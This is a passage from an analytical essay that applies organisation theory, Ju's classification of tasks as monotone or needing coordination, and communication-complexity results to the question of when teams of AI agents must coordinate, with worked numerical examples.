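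An organisation can respond by reducing the information it needs. It may add slack, such as later deadlines, spare stock or looser targets. In the company budget, it could give each of the five agents a fixed 8 million dollars and hold the remaining 10 million in reserve. No agent would have to report anything, but some of the money might go unused. An organisation can also create self-contained units, each with everything it needs for its own product or customer. A support agent that looks up orders itself is self-contained, but it has more to hold in its context.

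Otherwise the organisation has to process more information. It can strengthen the hierarchy, for instance with a computer system that keeps a running total of requests for the manager. Or it can create lateral links, so that people in different departments settle a matter directly. In Anthropic's code-review example, a lateral link would let the security agent tell the architecture agent about the login flaw, though both agents would have more messages to read.

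An organisation that does none of these things still gets slack, because its work comes out late or over budget. Similarly, if an agent team's orchestrator has no capacity to compare the partial results, the team produces worse work, whether or not anyone chose to accept that.

### Malone and Crowston's list of dependencies

By the 1990s, researchers in economics, computer science and organisation theory were all studying coordination, often without knowing of one another's work. Malone and Crowston tried to connect this research in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994). They define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". The definition is broad enough to include carrying parts from one workshop to the next, which would count only as communication in the theory of distributed databases. They list common dependencies and typical ways of managing each. This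 table adds examples with agents.

| Dependency | Typical mechanisms | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | First come, first served; priorities; budgets; a manager's decision; bidding | Five agents request money from one budget |
| Producer and consumer: one must finish before the other starts | Notification, sequencing, tracking | A tester waits for the code |
| Producer and consumer: the product must reach its user | Keeping a stock, delivery just in time | One agent saves its results in a file for another |
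| Producer and consumer: the product must be usable | Standard formats, asking users, designing together | Two agents agree on the format of the data they exchange |
| Simultaneity: things must, or must not, happen at the same time | Scheduling, synchronisation | Two agents must not edit the same line at once |
| Task and subtask | Choosing a goal, dividing it | An orchestrator plans the work |

Malone and Crowston's list helps with the shared budget, which doesn't fit easily into Thompson's types. The task looks pooled because no work flows between the five agents, yet standard rules such as "ask for no more than 50 million" don't prevent the overspending. Ju classes shared budgets as reciprocal instead, since one agent's request can rule out another's. Malone and Crowston's list covers the budget as a shared resource and gives the mechanisms a manager would consider.

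They don't regard the list as complete, and one of their additions, the shared-characteristics dependency, matters for agents. It arises, for example, when several people in an office want to buy a new rug and have to agree on its colour rather than divide it up. The two subagents in Yan's Flappy Bird example had the same problem with their art style. They weren't competing for a limited resource and neither had to wait for the other, so someone who looked only for shared resources and handoffs would have missed the problem.

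Malone and Crowston also report models by Malone and Smith that compare ways of assigning tasks. In a decentralised market, whoever has a task announces it to everyone who might do it, collects bids and picks one. The market copes well when a worker fails but needs many messages. Central assignment needs less coordination but is more vulnerable to failures. A hierarchy in which each product has its own workers also needs little coordination, but it leaves some of them idle. Malone and Smith first developed the models to design computer networks and later used them to explain historical changes in the structure of firms.

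Malone and Crowston hesitated to call all this a "theory", describing the field as "intriguing analogies, scattered results, and partial frameworks". Their list can help a designer notice a dependency and think of several ways to manage it, but it doesn't estimate the resources each one would take.

### The problem of measurement

Thompson's types rank interdependence without measuring it. McCann and Galbraith asked in 1981 whether three pooled dependencies amount to more or less interdependence than one reciprocal dependency, which the types can't settle. Victor and Blackburn add that the types don't distinguish dependence from conflict. Thompson had assumed that groups are more likely to come into conflict the more they depend on each other. Ju credits Victor and Blackburn with the broader complaint that the types mix structural, behavioural and evaluative dimensions, but Victor and Blackburn's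 own objections are narrower.

In 1979 McCann and Ferry proposed a measure of what units exchange, which adds up the number of different resources, the amount of each, how often units exchange them, how soon losing them would affect a unit, and how valuable they are. Most of this would be easy to count for agents, whose messages and files leave a record. Victor and Blackburn object that the measure leaves out cases where units depend on each other's timing. For example, a factory may receive all its materials and still have to stop because they came on the wrong day.

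Their alternative comes from social psychology. They ask how much of a unit's result depends on its own action, how much on another unit's action, and how much on whether the two actions match. The index of dependence is

(other² + match²) / (own² + other² + match²),

which runs from 0 for complete independence to 1 for complete dependence. In their example, a credit manager loses 4 points by approving a risky order and gains 2 by making the same decision as the sales manager. The index is 4 / (16 + 4) = 0.20. Victor and Blackburn print 0.33, which is what one gets by forgetting to square the numbers.

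A second index, the index of correspondence, measures conflict. Suppose each manager's own decision is worth 6 points to that manager, and the other's decision is worth 3. The index of dependence is then 9 / 45 = 0.20 for both. With a reliable customer, both managers want both of them to approve the order, and the index of correspondence is +0.8. With a doubtful customer, the sales manager wants both to approve and the credit manager wants both to refuse. The index of correspondence is then −0.8, though neither manager has become more dependent on the other.

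Victor and Blackburn expect more dependence between units to call for more direct contact, and more conflict to call for rules and someone with the authority to decide. In the company budget example, five agents told to get as much as possible for their own divisions could discuss the cuts for a long time, and an orchestrator with authority over the total would probably do better. But the designer can also remove much of the conflict by telling all five to find the best split for the company.

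The indices remained hard to use. In 1987 Victor and Blackburn knew of no study that had measured them directly in an organisation, and a 1984 attempt to estimate the underlying values from the reports of car dealers and distributors had serious reliability problems. Raveendran and colleagues, who based their 2020 review on 236 articles and several dozen books, still found interdependence poorly defined. They distinguish dependence between tasks, between goals (which covers the managers' disagreement) and between what people know. This last kind can require coordination even when the tasks seem separate.

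### How large a team should be

Even with the right mechanism, coordination usually costs more as a team grows. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1994; first published 1992) model the trade-off between that cost and the gain from specialising. They argue that coordination costs limit the division of labour more often than the size of the market does, which Adam Smith had identified as the limit.

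In their model, making a product requires a whole range of tasks, and neglecting any one of them holds up the rest. A team of n identical workers divides the range equally. Each worker covers 1/n of it and so has n times as long for each task as someone who does everything. Part of that time goes into practice, which makes the rest more productive. Output per worker before coordination costs is therefore

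B(n) = A × n^θ,

where A reflects general knowledge and θ is the strength of the gain from practice. If C(n) is the coordination cost per worker, net output per worker is B(n) − C(n). The best team size is where one more member would add as much to B as to C.

Suppose that A is 10, θ is 0.5, and each additional member adds 2 units to everyone's coordination cost.

| Team size | Output per worker before coordination | Coordination cost per worker | Net output per worker |
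|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 2 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 6 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 24.5 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 9 | 30.0 | 16 | 14.0 |
| 16 | 40.0 | 30 | 10.0 |

The best team size is six. The sixth member raises each worker's output by about 2.1 and the coordination cost by 2, while a seventh would raise output by less than 2. A team of 16 does no better per worker than one person alone. The best size depends heavily on the coordination cost. If each additional member adds 4 units instead of 2, the best team has two members and yields 10.1 per worker, against 10 for one person alone. If each adds only 1, the best team has 25.

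The table gives output per worker because Becker and Murphy assume that teams maximise income per member. Total net output is still higher with nine workers (126) than with six (87). Somebody who cares only about the total and has agents to spare would choose a larger team than somebody who pays for every token. The model also leaves out how long the team takes, though saving time is often the reason for using a team.

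In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner described a similar balance, in which a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus its process losses. In the table, six workers have a potential of 24.5 each and lose 10. Potential depends on how a task combines individual efforts. If three agents each have a 60 per cent chance of solving a problem, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will solve it 93.6 per cent of the time. If they choose an answer by majority vote, they will be right only 64.8 per cent of the time. Voting loses most of the potential gain over a single agent, although the agents are just as capable. Steiner's formula is true by definition, so it explains nothing unless somebody can estimate the potential separately.

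### Which claims depend on people

Malone and Crowston looked for ideas that apply to people, computers and even bees, but they thought motives mattered far more in human organisations. A programmer usually controls a program's incentives completely, but a manager has to understand people's complicated motives. Several of the causes Becker and Murphy give for coordination costs involve such motives. People have more incentive to shirk when they get a smaller share of the output, and specialists can hold up everyone else to extract a better deal. Steiner counted both lost motivation and poor coordination as process losses.

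An agent doesn't receive a share of the output, so it doesn't have this reason to do less in a larger team. It may still do too little, as Anthropic's checking agents did, so designers still have to check the work. But they can't assume that what makes people slack off in large groups also affects agents. Becker and Murphy's remaining reason is that misleading messages and poor coordination cause more breakdowns as the number of specialists grows. This doesn't depend on motives, so it applies directly to agents.

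The gain from specialising is more doubtful. Surgeons improve by operating, and that kind of improvement is why output rises with n in Becker and Murphy's model. Copies of the same language model usually don't improve with practice, because working on a task doesn't change the underlying model. If practice adds nothing, θ is 0, and the best team in the example has one member at any coordination cost above zero. Agents can still gain from fewer tools or a cleaner context, but the lack of gain from practice may help explain why Anthropic found that a single agent with loadable instructions often beat subagents. The case for a team of identical models therefore rests mainly on time, context or independent attempts.

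Fast communication changes the burden of coordination but doesn't remove it. Thompson ranked mutual adjustment as the most demanding mechanism when it meant meetings, and he wanted reciprocal groups to be local because distance made talking harder. Agents can exchange pages of text in seconds from anywhere, but every agent that receives a message has to process it, which uses tokens and context space. A new agent also has to read about the project before it can help, like the newcomers to late software projects in Brooks's law. For agents, the closest equivalent of putting people in one room is putting the work in one context.

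Galbraith's argument holds fairly well for AI agents, even though it was built on human cognition. Orchestrators have limited context, much as managers have limited attention, and both become bottlenecks when too many exceptions reach them. But the size of the limit differs, and for orchestrators it changes with each generation of models, so an organisation chart that suits people is a poor guide to how many subagents one orchestrator can direct.

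Some of Thompson's reasoning about growth also depends on the workers being people. He proposed that organisations grow until the component that is hardest to reduce is almost fully occupied. A hospital that employs a specialist wants enough patients to fill the specialist's day. An agent billed by the token costs nothing while idle, so nobody needs to find more work for it.

The dependencies themselves don't come from human limits. Two purchases of 60 exceed a budget of 100 whoever makes them, and a tester can't test code that doesn't exist. Ju's simulations are a small test of whether Thompson's distinctions apply to AI agents. Agents that saw only their own instructions produced a valid result in 119 of 120 runs on four pooled tasks, such as writing separate marketing pieces, but in none of the runs on tasks with shared limits. This supports the idea that clear instructions are enough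 for pooled work. However, in the coordinated runs Ju used an orchestrator for every kind of task and didn't compare it with a schedule or direct discussion, so the runs don't test Thompson's claim that a different mechanism takes the least effort for each pattern.

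## Classifying a task before splitting it

Thompson sorted work by how it flows between units, and the CALM theorem sorts tasks by whether new information can overturn an earlier result. Ju, of Johns Hopkins University's business school, connects the two in a February 2026 paper that was substantially revised that July. If the connection holds, someone who knows how the parts of a task depend on one another can tell, before paying for a team, whether agents must coordinate to get the task right.

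### From patterns of work to monotonicity

Ju calls the central result the bridge theorem. It has one part for each of Thompson's patterns.

Formally, work is pooled if separate agents can take the parts, no agent's work depends on what another does, each part is monotone on its own, and the results combine into the smallest outcome that contains all of them. For the regional reports, combining means putting them in the folder. Pooled work is monotone because a longer history gives each agent at least as much to work with as a shorter one, so each agent's result never shrinks, and neither does the combination.

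Sequential work is monotone too, provided that it runs as an ordered handoff, with each stage waiting for the output it depends on. Write o ⪯ o′ if outcome o′ extends outcome o. The definition requires every stage f to preserve this order:

o ⪯ o′ ⇒ f(o) ⪯ f(o′).

If two stages both do this, so does the chain, because f₁(o) ⪯ f₁(o′) and therefore f₂(f₁(o)) ⪯ f₂(f₁(o′)).

The requirement that each stage preserve the order is easy to overlook. Suppose one agent collects customer complaints and the next lists every complaint about delivery. More complaints can only add to the list, so the second stage preserves the order. If the second agent instead names the most common complaint, another batch can change its answer from "late delivery" to "damaged goods". Most managers would call both pipelines sequential, but only the first fits the definition. The second pipeline still gives the right answer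 if the collecting agent has finished for good before the next one starts.

Reciprocal work can fall on either side, depending on the feedback. Feedback is additive if the agent that gets it can keep everything it has produced, and retractive if the agent has to withdraw or replace something. Agents that look for security flaws and post what they find give one another additive feedback, since a posted flaw may suggest where else to look but doesn't invalidate the other findings. If they also check one another's findings and strike out the false ones, the feedback is retractive, because an agent may have to remove flaws it has already listed.

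The same distinction applies to a sequence with a reviewer at the end. The task stays monotone if an editor only appends notes to a finished chapter, but not if the editor can send the chapter back for rewriting. An organisation chart shows an arrow from the editor back to the writer in both cases, so you can't tell from the chart whether the task needs coordination.

### Five questions

Few people will want to write out histories and orders for an ordinary task, so Ju turns the theorem into five questions. Whoever plans the work asks them in this order and stops at the first decisive answer.

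| | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the parts draw on a shared, finite resource? | Needs coordination | Go on |
| 2 | Does any condition require that something be absent? | Needs coordination | Go on |
| 3 | Can one agent's output make another's logically incorrect? | Needs coordination | Go on |
| 4 | Does correctness depend on the specific content of another agent's output? | Needs coordination | Go on |
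| 5 | Can all the outputs always be combined into a valid result? | No coordination needed | Needs coordination |

The regional reports pass all five questions. The writers share no limited resource, the task doesn't require anything to be absent, no report can make another false, none depends on what another contains, and any five reports can go in one folder. Ju uses nearly the same example, a market analysis of five regions, and classifies it as monotone. The company budget fails the first question because the five requests draw on the same 50 million dollars.

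Hiring can also be classified from the first question alone. Suppose three teams each want to hire one person from the same ten candidates, and each candidate can take only one job. If the teams chose at random, at least two would want the same person 28 per cent of the time (1 − 9/10 × 8/10). In practice the teams don't choose at random, and three copies of one model reading the same ten applications may well rank the same candidate first. As with the budget, the choices can conflict even though each is sensible on its own.

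A manual whose chapters must all use the same terms shows a dependency only at the fourth question. Words aren't scarce, nothing has to be absent, and a chapter that refers to "clients" isn't made false by another that refers to "customers". But the manual is wrong if the two chapters use different terms, so whether one chapter is acceptable depends on the specific content of the other. Ju classes the manual as reciprocal work that needs coordination.

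If somebody writes a glossary first and gives it to every writer, each chapter depends on the glossary instead of on the other chapters, and the answer to the fourth question becomes no. This helps explain why Ju classes one simulated task as pooled and monotone. In that task, four agents write an email, social media posts, a blog article and a press release for one product, and the result is valid only if they don't contradict one another on the product's name or selling point. The manual has the same kind of condition, so the two tasks' labels are consistent only if the four writers get the name and selling point in advance. The classification therefore depends on the agents' instructions as well as on the work itself.

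The question about absence covers conclusions such as "none of our suppliers is on the sanctions list" or "this program has no security flaws". These conclusions have to wait until every agent has finished.

The question about combining outputs matters most. It comes closest to the condition that Hellerstein proves for tasks with several right answers, which requires that any two permitted results have a common extension. The four questions before it help find out why a combination might fail. They are deliberately cautious, and the first is so broad that a literal reader would have almost every team coordinate. Even the five report writers share a finite resource, the money that pays for their tokens. The first question is useful only if the result must respect the limit and the agents could exceed it between them. For example, two agents that share a budget of 100 but can never spend more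 than 50 each have no conflict over it.

### How much work needs coordination

To find out how common each kind of task is, Ju went through a catalogue of business processes that the organisation APQC has maintained since 1992. Ju included all 65 processes that involved processing information, produced a defined output, existed across industries, and could be divided among a team of two to five agents.

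| What correctness requires | Workflows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the instructions | 39 | Analysing regional sales; drafting help articles; auditing compliance by domain |
| An ordered handoff | 9 | Passing invoices through approval; escalating support tickets |
| Coordination | 17 | Allocating an operating budget; scheduling jobs on shared production lines; choosing staff from one pool of applicants |

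Ju counts both the 39 and the 9 as monotone, which makes 74 per cent. Finance had the lowest share, 4 of 7 workflows, because much of the work is dividing money or credit among competing claims. All four risk and compliance workflows were monotone, and most were separate analyses that a company can file side by side.

All 17 of the workflows that need coordination allocate a shared, finite resource, so the first of the five questions would have been enough to separate them from the rest. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that shared limits are the most common reason for coordination in office work, as far as the process names show, but it hardly tests the questions about absence, retraction and content.

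In a much larger count, GPT-4.1 mini applied the five questions to 13,417 task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It classified 4,601 tasks as needing no coordination and 963 as needing only ordering, together 42 per cent of the total. This combined share was highest in the life, physical and social sciences, at 52 per cent, and lowest in management, at 32 per cent, where much of the work involves staffing, resources and negotiation between departments.

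Ju attributes the gap between 74 and 42 per cent to a difference between the sources. The APQC workflows already belong to teams, but an O*NET entry describes one worker's job, so the model had to make up a way for a team to divide the job and then classify that division. The 42 per cent therefore depends partly on the jobs and partly on how GPT-4.1 mini divided them.

### How much the theorem settles

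The bridge theorem is correct, but its definitions already contain most of its conclusion. Showing that a task is pooled in Ju's sense already requires showing that each part is monotone and that the results always merge, so very little remains to prove. The definition of sequential work likewise requires that no stage retract anything. The formal definition of reciprocal work requires that one agent's actions reduce what another may do, which excludes reciprocal work with additive feedback, although Ju discusses such work as a real possibility.

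Thompson's own definitions were looser, and by them the company budget looks pooled even though it needs coordination. So a manager can't use Thompson's label for a task to tell whether it needs coordination. The manager has to check whether the task meets the stricter definition, which amounts to answering the question the theorem was supposed to answer. The paper's value therefore depends on how reliably people and models can classify tasks.

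The fourth question gives one reason for doubt because, read strictly, it also classifies ordered handoffs as needing coordination. For example, a support specialist who takes over a ticket depends on what the previous agent wrote in it. One of Ju's worked examples is a report whose third section builds on its second, and under the fourth question it needs coordination. But the report is sequential, and under the theorem sequential work is monotone given an ordered handoff. If the nine ordered workflows were reclassified as non-monotone for the same reason, the monotone share would fall from 74 per cent to 60 per cent, or 39 of 65.

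Ju replies that the questions err towards too much coordination by design. One more question would remove most of the problem: does correctness depend on content that may still change? The answer is no for the third section of the report, which can rely on a finished second section, and yes for the chapters of the manual, which are being written at the same time.

Counting ordered work as free of coordination is also a problem, because Ju defines coordination as any mechanism that enforces ordering or synchronisation, which includes an ordered handoff. In the simulations, Ju treats the order as part of the task instead of something a designer adds. Whether ordered work is called coordination matters little for correctness but a lot for speed, because agents that must wait for one another can't work on the same job at the same time. For a manager who hopes to save time by running agents in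 parallel, the relevant count is the 39 workflows, not the 48.

### Who made the labels

One person, Ju, labeled each of the 65 workflows as needing coordination or not, and the models were checked against those labels. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each classified the workflows twice, once with the five questions and once with only the formal definitions. They agreed with Ju on 62 to 64 of the 65, and every disagreement was a monotone task that a model classified as needing coordination. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was between 0.89 and 0.96.

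The names of the 65 workflows make them easy to classify. According to Ju, the workflows that need coordination are all those whose names begin with "allocate", "assign", "schedule", "select" or "prioritize", and only those. A program that looked only at the first word would have scored 65 out of 65. The O*NET descriptions come from many occupations and don't follow this pattern, and Ju had no human labels for them, so the agreement on 65 workflows is weak evidence of accuracy on the other 13,417.

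The five questions didn't clearly help the models either. With them, GPT-4.1 mini made three errors instead of one, and Sonnet 4.5 made one instead of three. With so few errors, neither difference means much. Ju chose GPT-4.1 mini with the questions for the large count.

In the July revision, Ju now describes the labels as something to calibrate the models against, not as proof that a task is monotone. A model that has learned to agree with one person will also repeat that person's mistakes, and the check will count each mistake as a success.

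Ju also tried dividing ten of the workflows in another reasonable way, and three labels changed. Product reviews at fixed stages had needed only an ordered handoff, but needed coordination once a later review could reject an earlier specification. An investment budget stopped needing coordination when each division had its own share from the start. Assigning service technicians to jobs changed in the same direction when each region had its own technicians.

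These three changes barely affect the total. One workflow leaves the monotone group and two join it, so 49 of the 65 would be monotone, or 75 per cent. (This is slightly above the 60 to 74 per cent that Ju gives as the full range, which suggests that the range is too narrow.) If labels changed at the same rates across the whole list, roughly a quarter of them would be different, but the monotone share would still be about 70 per cent. Ten workflows are too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation shows how the overall share can stay about the same while individual labels change. Someone deciding how to divide a particular job needs the label for that job, and the overall share is little help.

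### What the simulations test

The ten tasks in Ju's simulations came from the same 65 workflows. Four were pooled, two needed an ordered handoff, and the other four were the shared-limit tasks on which teams without an orchestrator never produced a valid result. The limits were $50 million for five divisions, 25 new posts for five departments, 200 points of estimated effort for a programming schedule, and 40 hours on each of two production lines for four products. A language model judged whether the results were valid, and a simple program that added up the requests gave the same verdict on all 120 shared-limit runs without an orchestrator.

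The 120 runs are weaker evidence than 120 independent runs would be, because Ju ran the models at temperature 0. At that setting, a model almost always picks its most likely next token, so ten repetitions of one task tend to produce similar results. The failures are closer to twelve separate results, one for each combination of task and model.

A more serious doubt is whether the agents knew the budget limit. A budget passed if it included all five divisions and totaled no more than 50 million, even if the money was poorly allocated. Five agents that each asked for 10 million would have passed without communicating, but to do that they would have had to know the limit and how many others shared it. Ju writes that each agent without an orchestrator received "only its sub-task description". The paper prints the criteria for a valid result but not those descriptions, so it is unclear whether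 the agents were told about the 50 million.

If the descriptions left out the limit, the agents broke a rule they hadn't been given, which would happen on any task with a secret rule, monotone or not. If the descriptions included it, five agents that knew the limit still asked for too much in total, which would be much better evidence that knowing a limit is not enough. The comparison with the coordinated runs can't show which explanation is right, because the orchestrator both introduced the limit and settled the conflicts. A third set of runs, in which the agents knew the limit and the number of divisions but had no orchestrator, could have shown this.

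Such agents might well succeed by splitting the money equally. This wouldn't refute the CALM theorem, because an equal split is a commitment the agents make in advance, through a rule they all happen to follow. It works for the budget because the test accepts any split. It would work badly for a company in which one division needs 30 million and another needs 2, and no agent could discover that difference from its own division's figures.

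GPT-4.1 mini judged every run, whichever model had done the work, and some of its verdicts appear to be wrong. On the coordinated shared-limit runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, the program that adds up totals agreed with the judge on only 22 of the 37 results it could read. According to Ju, every disagreement arose because the judge checked the agents' first requests instead of the orchestrator's final allocation. The coordinated teams therefore probably did better than the verdicts imply, which strengthens the contrast with the uncoordinated teams.

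The same judge may have distorted the two ordered tasks in another way. In one of them, three agents in turn assess a product's technical, market and financial prospects, each referring to the earlier assessments, which it had even in the runs without an orchestrator. GPT-4.1 mini was valid in every run, but Haiku 4.5 was valid in only one in ten. As with the support tickets, Ju attributes the difference to the models' capability. A judge that more readily accepts text in its own style would produce the same pattern, and the paper doesn't test for it. Whatever the cause, one valid run in ten is hardly better than none, and the classification had predicted that an ordered handoff would be enough.

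Ju describes the simulations as controlled illustrations, not observations of organisations. Ju also notes that real coordination failures usually appear as rework or a gradual loss of quality, while a simulated result is either valid or invalid.

### Hidden constraints

Classifications go wrong mostly because of unwritten conditions. Ju says the method fails most dangerously when a task looks monotone but its parts have to be consistent in a way the instructions don't mention.

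In one of the simulated tasks, for example, four agents write specifications for the login, search, reporting and notification parts of a software product. Each specification has to include the part's scope, the ways other programs can call it, and the data it stores. Ju classes the task as pooled, and a result is valid if all four documents are present and complete. But if search is specified to store a user's identity as a number and notifications to store it as text, the result still counts as valid even though the software won't work when somebody builds it.

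Such mismatches occur when agents write real code. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a subagent whose code returned file permissions as an integer, while the subagent writing the tests expected text such as "755". Other tests assumed the wrong inputs for functions. When the main agent combined the pieces and ran the tests for the first time, nine failed, and it had to reconcile the work.

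A careful planner could have foreseen that clash. Tests depend on the specific content of the code they test, so the answer to the fourth question is yes, and the code could still change because both subagents were working at once. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* describes another case that is harder to foresee. A subagent working on Markdown saved a file of sample data for its tests, and a second subagent working on JSON then overwrote it by saving its own sample data under the same file name. The Markdown subagent carried on with the wrong data and didn't notice. Because the two formats are unrelated, anyone who classified the task from its description would have called it pooled.

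Sometimes the condition is written down but never reaches the agent that has to meet it. In one test, the coding product Kimi Code had to rebuild icecream, a small Python library that was required to make certain information about itself available to programs that import it. The main agent did not pass this requirement to the packaging subagent when it divided the work, and the subagent returned the relevant file unchanged.

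Ordinary business work has hidden constraints too. The 39 workflows that supposedly need no coordination include preparing financial statements for each of a company's legal entities. If one subsidiary has lent money to another, the loan should appear in both statements at the same amount. Two agents, each working from its own subsidiary's records, could disagree about the loan. The list also includes planning delivery routes, which is pooled only as long as the routes don't compete for the same lorries.

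The safest way to apply the fifth question is therefore to try it on particular outputs. People who picture one market report in euros with figures for 2025 and another in dollars with figures for 2026 will notice that the instructions have to fix both the currency and the year. If asked only in general whether five market reports can be combined, most will say yes. Picturing outputs won't reveal every constraint, and it probably wouldn't have revealed the file name. Ju recommends checking the results as well as classifying the task, partly because language models don't reliably do what a task requires, even when it is well classified.

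A classification can also go out of date. Ju labels each task once, before the work starts, and leaves reclassifying during the work to future research. If an editor decides halfway through that the five regional reports may total no more than 100 pages, the writers now share a finite resource, and reports that were each fine on their own may be too long together.

### Why the two errors differ in cost

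Coordinating agents on a task that doesn't need it uses tokens and time on checks that are unnecessary for correctness, while skipping coordination on a task that needs it produces a wrong result. Ju concludes that designers should choose coordination whenever they're unsure.

How unsure they have to be depends on the amounts. Let K be the extra cost of coordinating, L the loss from a wrong result, and p the chance that the task needs coordination. If coordination always prevents the error and the error always happens without it, then coordinating pays when

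p × L > K, or p > K / L.

Suppose coordination adds 2 dollars to a job and a wrong result costs 100 dollars. Coordinating is then worthwhile if the chance that the task needs it is above 2 per cent. Ju's advice is right for a job like this, and "probably independent" is not a good enough reason to skip coordination.

But L depends on whether anybody notices the error in time. A program can add up five budget requests for almost nothing. If the total is too high and a repair costs 5 dollars, the threshold rises from 2 per cent to 2/5, or 40 per cent. It may then be cheaper to let the agents work separately, check the total, and repair it when necessary. (The check is itself a very small reconciling step.) This doesn't work if an agent has already spent the money, or if no program can check for the error, as when two chapters of a report rest on opposite assumptions about interest rates.

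The errors also differ in how easily people learn from them. Unnecessary coordination adds to the bill every time, so somebody will eventually ask whether the team needs all those messages. A missing check may cause no trouble for months, because the agents' separate choices happen to be compatible. If three hiring teams each picked one candidate at random from the same ten, they would avoid a clash 72 per cent of the time, and after several successful rounds a manager could easily conclude that the teams had no need to talk.

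Ju's rule treats unnecessary coordination only as a waste of money, but coordination can also cause errors. An orchestrator that rewrites five good reports into one can introduce mistakes, and agents that read one another's drafts may all adopt the same wrong figure. If coordinating carries this risk, the designer has to count the expected loss against coordination before comparing the two options. For tasks that are very likely independent, that can make it better to let the agents work separately.

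## Tasks whose facts are spread among several agents

Ju's five questions mostly concern whether one agent's work can conflict with another's. Agents can also depend on one another because no single agent has all the facts needed for the answer.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its two factories share a supplier, and gives each factory's records to a different agent. The task is monotone, because once somebody finds a supplier in both sets of records, further records can't undo the finding. But neither agent can find a match from its own records, so at least one of them has to tell the other something. The CALM theorem allows for this by permitting any messages that only move facts around. The agents can send names whenever they like, and whoever sees a match first can report it. They need communication but not coordination. (The answer "no", like any other claim that something is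 absent, would have to wait for all the records.)

### How much two agents must tell each other

Andrew Yao founded the field of communication complexity in 1979 to work out how many bits, or single yes/no signals, such a task requires. In the basic model, Alice and Bob each have a list of n yes/no answers and want to find out something that depends on both lists. They can do unlimited computation, and only the bits they exchange are counted. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) explains that the main purpose of such a generous model is to prove what is impossible. If two parties with unlimited computing power need n bits, two agents using a better language model will need at least n bits too.

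The simplest problem is to decide whether the two lists are identical. Suppose two agents, using different files, have each checked whether a supplier ships abroad, holds a safety certificate and accepts returns. There are eight possible lists, so there are eight cases in which the agents' lists match. If the agents exchange at most two bits, they can have only four different conversations, so at least two of the eight cases must lead to the same conversation. Suppose these are the case where both agents have yes-yes-no and the case where both have yes-no-no.

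Now suppose Alice has yes-yes-no and Bob has yes-no-no. Each sends messages based only on their own list and the conversation so far, so they will have the same conversation again and wrongly conclude that their lists match. Two bits are therefore too few. A list of n items has 2ⁿ possible versions, and the same argument shows that certainty takes at least n bits, so Alice can hardly do better than send her whole list.

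If the agents accept a small chance of error, they need far fewer bits. Suppose they both know the same random selection of items, made by tossing a coin for each item. Alice counts her yeses among the selected items and tells Bob whether the count is odd or even. If the selection is the second and third items, Alice has one yes and Bob has none, so Bob knows the lists differ. If it is the first and third, each has one yes, so Bob misses the difference.

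When the lists differ, each selection reveals it exactly half the time. Including an item on which they differ adds one to Alice's count or to Bob's, but not to both, so exactly one of the two results of that item's coin toss makes the odd-or-even signals disagree. The chance of missing the difference is a quarter after two selections and less than one in a thousand after ten. Ten bits are therefore enough for this accuracy, however long the lists are. If the agents have no shared source of random numbers, they need on the order of log n bits, which is still very few.

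The shared-supplier problem is much harder. Suppose each list records, for each of n possible suppliers, whether the factory buys from it. To decide whether the two factories share a supplier, the agents must exchange on the order of n bits, even if they may be wrong a third of the time. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved this in 1992, and Razborov simplified the proof the same year. Roughly speaking, a random odd-or-even check has a good chance of detecting any difference between two lists, but a short summary is unlikely to reveal one shared supplier among thousands.

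These results are for the worst case, where the lists are long and contain many yeses. If each factory buys from only ten of a million possible suppliers, an agent can send the ten names in about 200 bits, at 20 bits each. Agent teams often have this easier kind of problem because only a few of the facts in their files matter, but an agent may not know which ones.

How much agents need to communicate also depends on who speaks first. Suppose Alice has 1,000 one-bit answers and Bob needs only one of them. If only Alice may speak, she has to send about 1,000 bits, because she doesn't know which answer he needs. If Bob first sends the number of the item, he uses ten bits and Alice replies with one. A subagent that returns a single report has the same problem as Alice when only she may speak, unless the orchestrator has told it what to look for. In Anthropic's order-history example, the short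 summary is safe only if the support agent knew which details to request.

### Predicting what another agent will do

Alice and Bob follow a procedure they agreed on beforehand. Agents without such an agreement may have to guess what the others know or will do. *Organization Design: The Epistemic Interdependence Perspective* (Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen, 2012) calls this epistemic interdependence. *Coordinated Exploration* (Knudsen and Srikanth, 2014) defines it as a situation in which one agent's best choices depend on accurately predicting another's actions.

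The need to coordinate is different from dependence between tasks. According to Raveendran and colleagues, the 2012 paper argues that agents need to coordinate only if their goals are linked and each has to act before seeing what the other does. A tester depends heavily on the programmer's code, but has nothing to predict if the code is finished before testing starts. Two agents searching separate archives don't depend on each other's results to search, but if they have to stop once they have found 20 sources between them, how long each should continue depends on how much the other will find.

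Two agents can coordinate if one waits to see what the other does, which takes time, or if both get enough information in advance to predict each other. In Yan's Flappy Bird example, giving both subagents a short description of the art style would have let each predict roughly what the other was going to draw.

Agents built on the same model may predict each other unusually well, since each can consider what it would do itself. In a writing workshop that Anthropic ran, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. This similarity helps when agents need to match, as with the art style, but hurts when they need to differ, as when three teams hire from the same ten candidates.

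More communication doesn't always help either. Knudsen and Srikanth simulated two specialists searching for a good joint design, such as a windmill blade that has to be both strong and aerodynamic. If both change something and the result gets worse, neither can tell whose change caused it, and the one who was right may give up a correct belief. Sharing knowledge reduces this "mutual confusion" but increases "joint myopia", in which the specialists steer each other towards a narrow range of designs too early. The simulation involved neither people nor language models, so it doesn't show how much communication is best for a real team. But groups of language models also settle too early on what they already agree about.

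### Hidden profiles

The standard test for such tasks is the hidden profile, which the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985 (*Consilience*, 2026). The facts known to every member favour one option, but the facts each known to only one member favour another once the group combines them.

Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, and all the facts count equally. All four know the same three points in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different point in favour of candidate B. Each agent alone prefers A, three points to one, but together they have four points for B and three for A. The choice is also non-monotone, meaning that another point can reverse it, so the agents have to share their points and wait for all of them before deciding.

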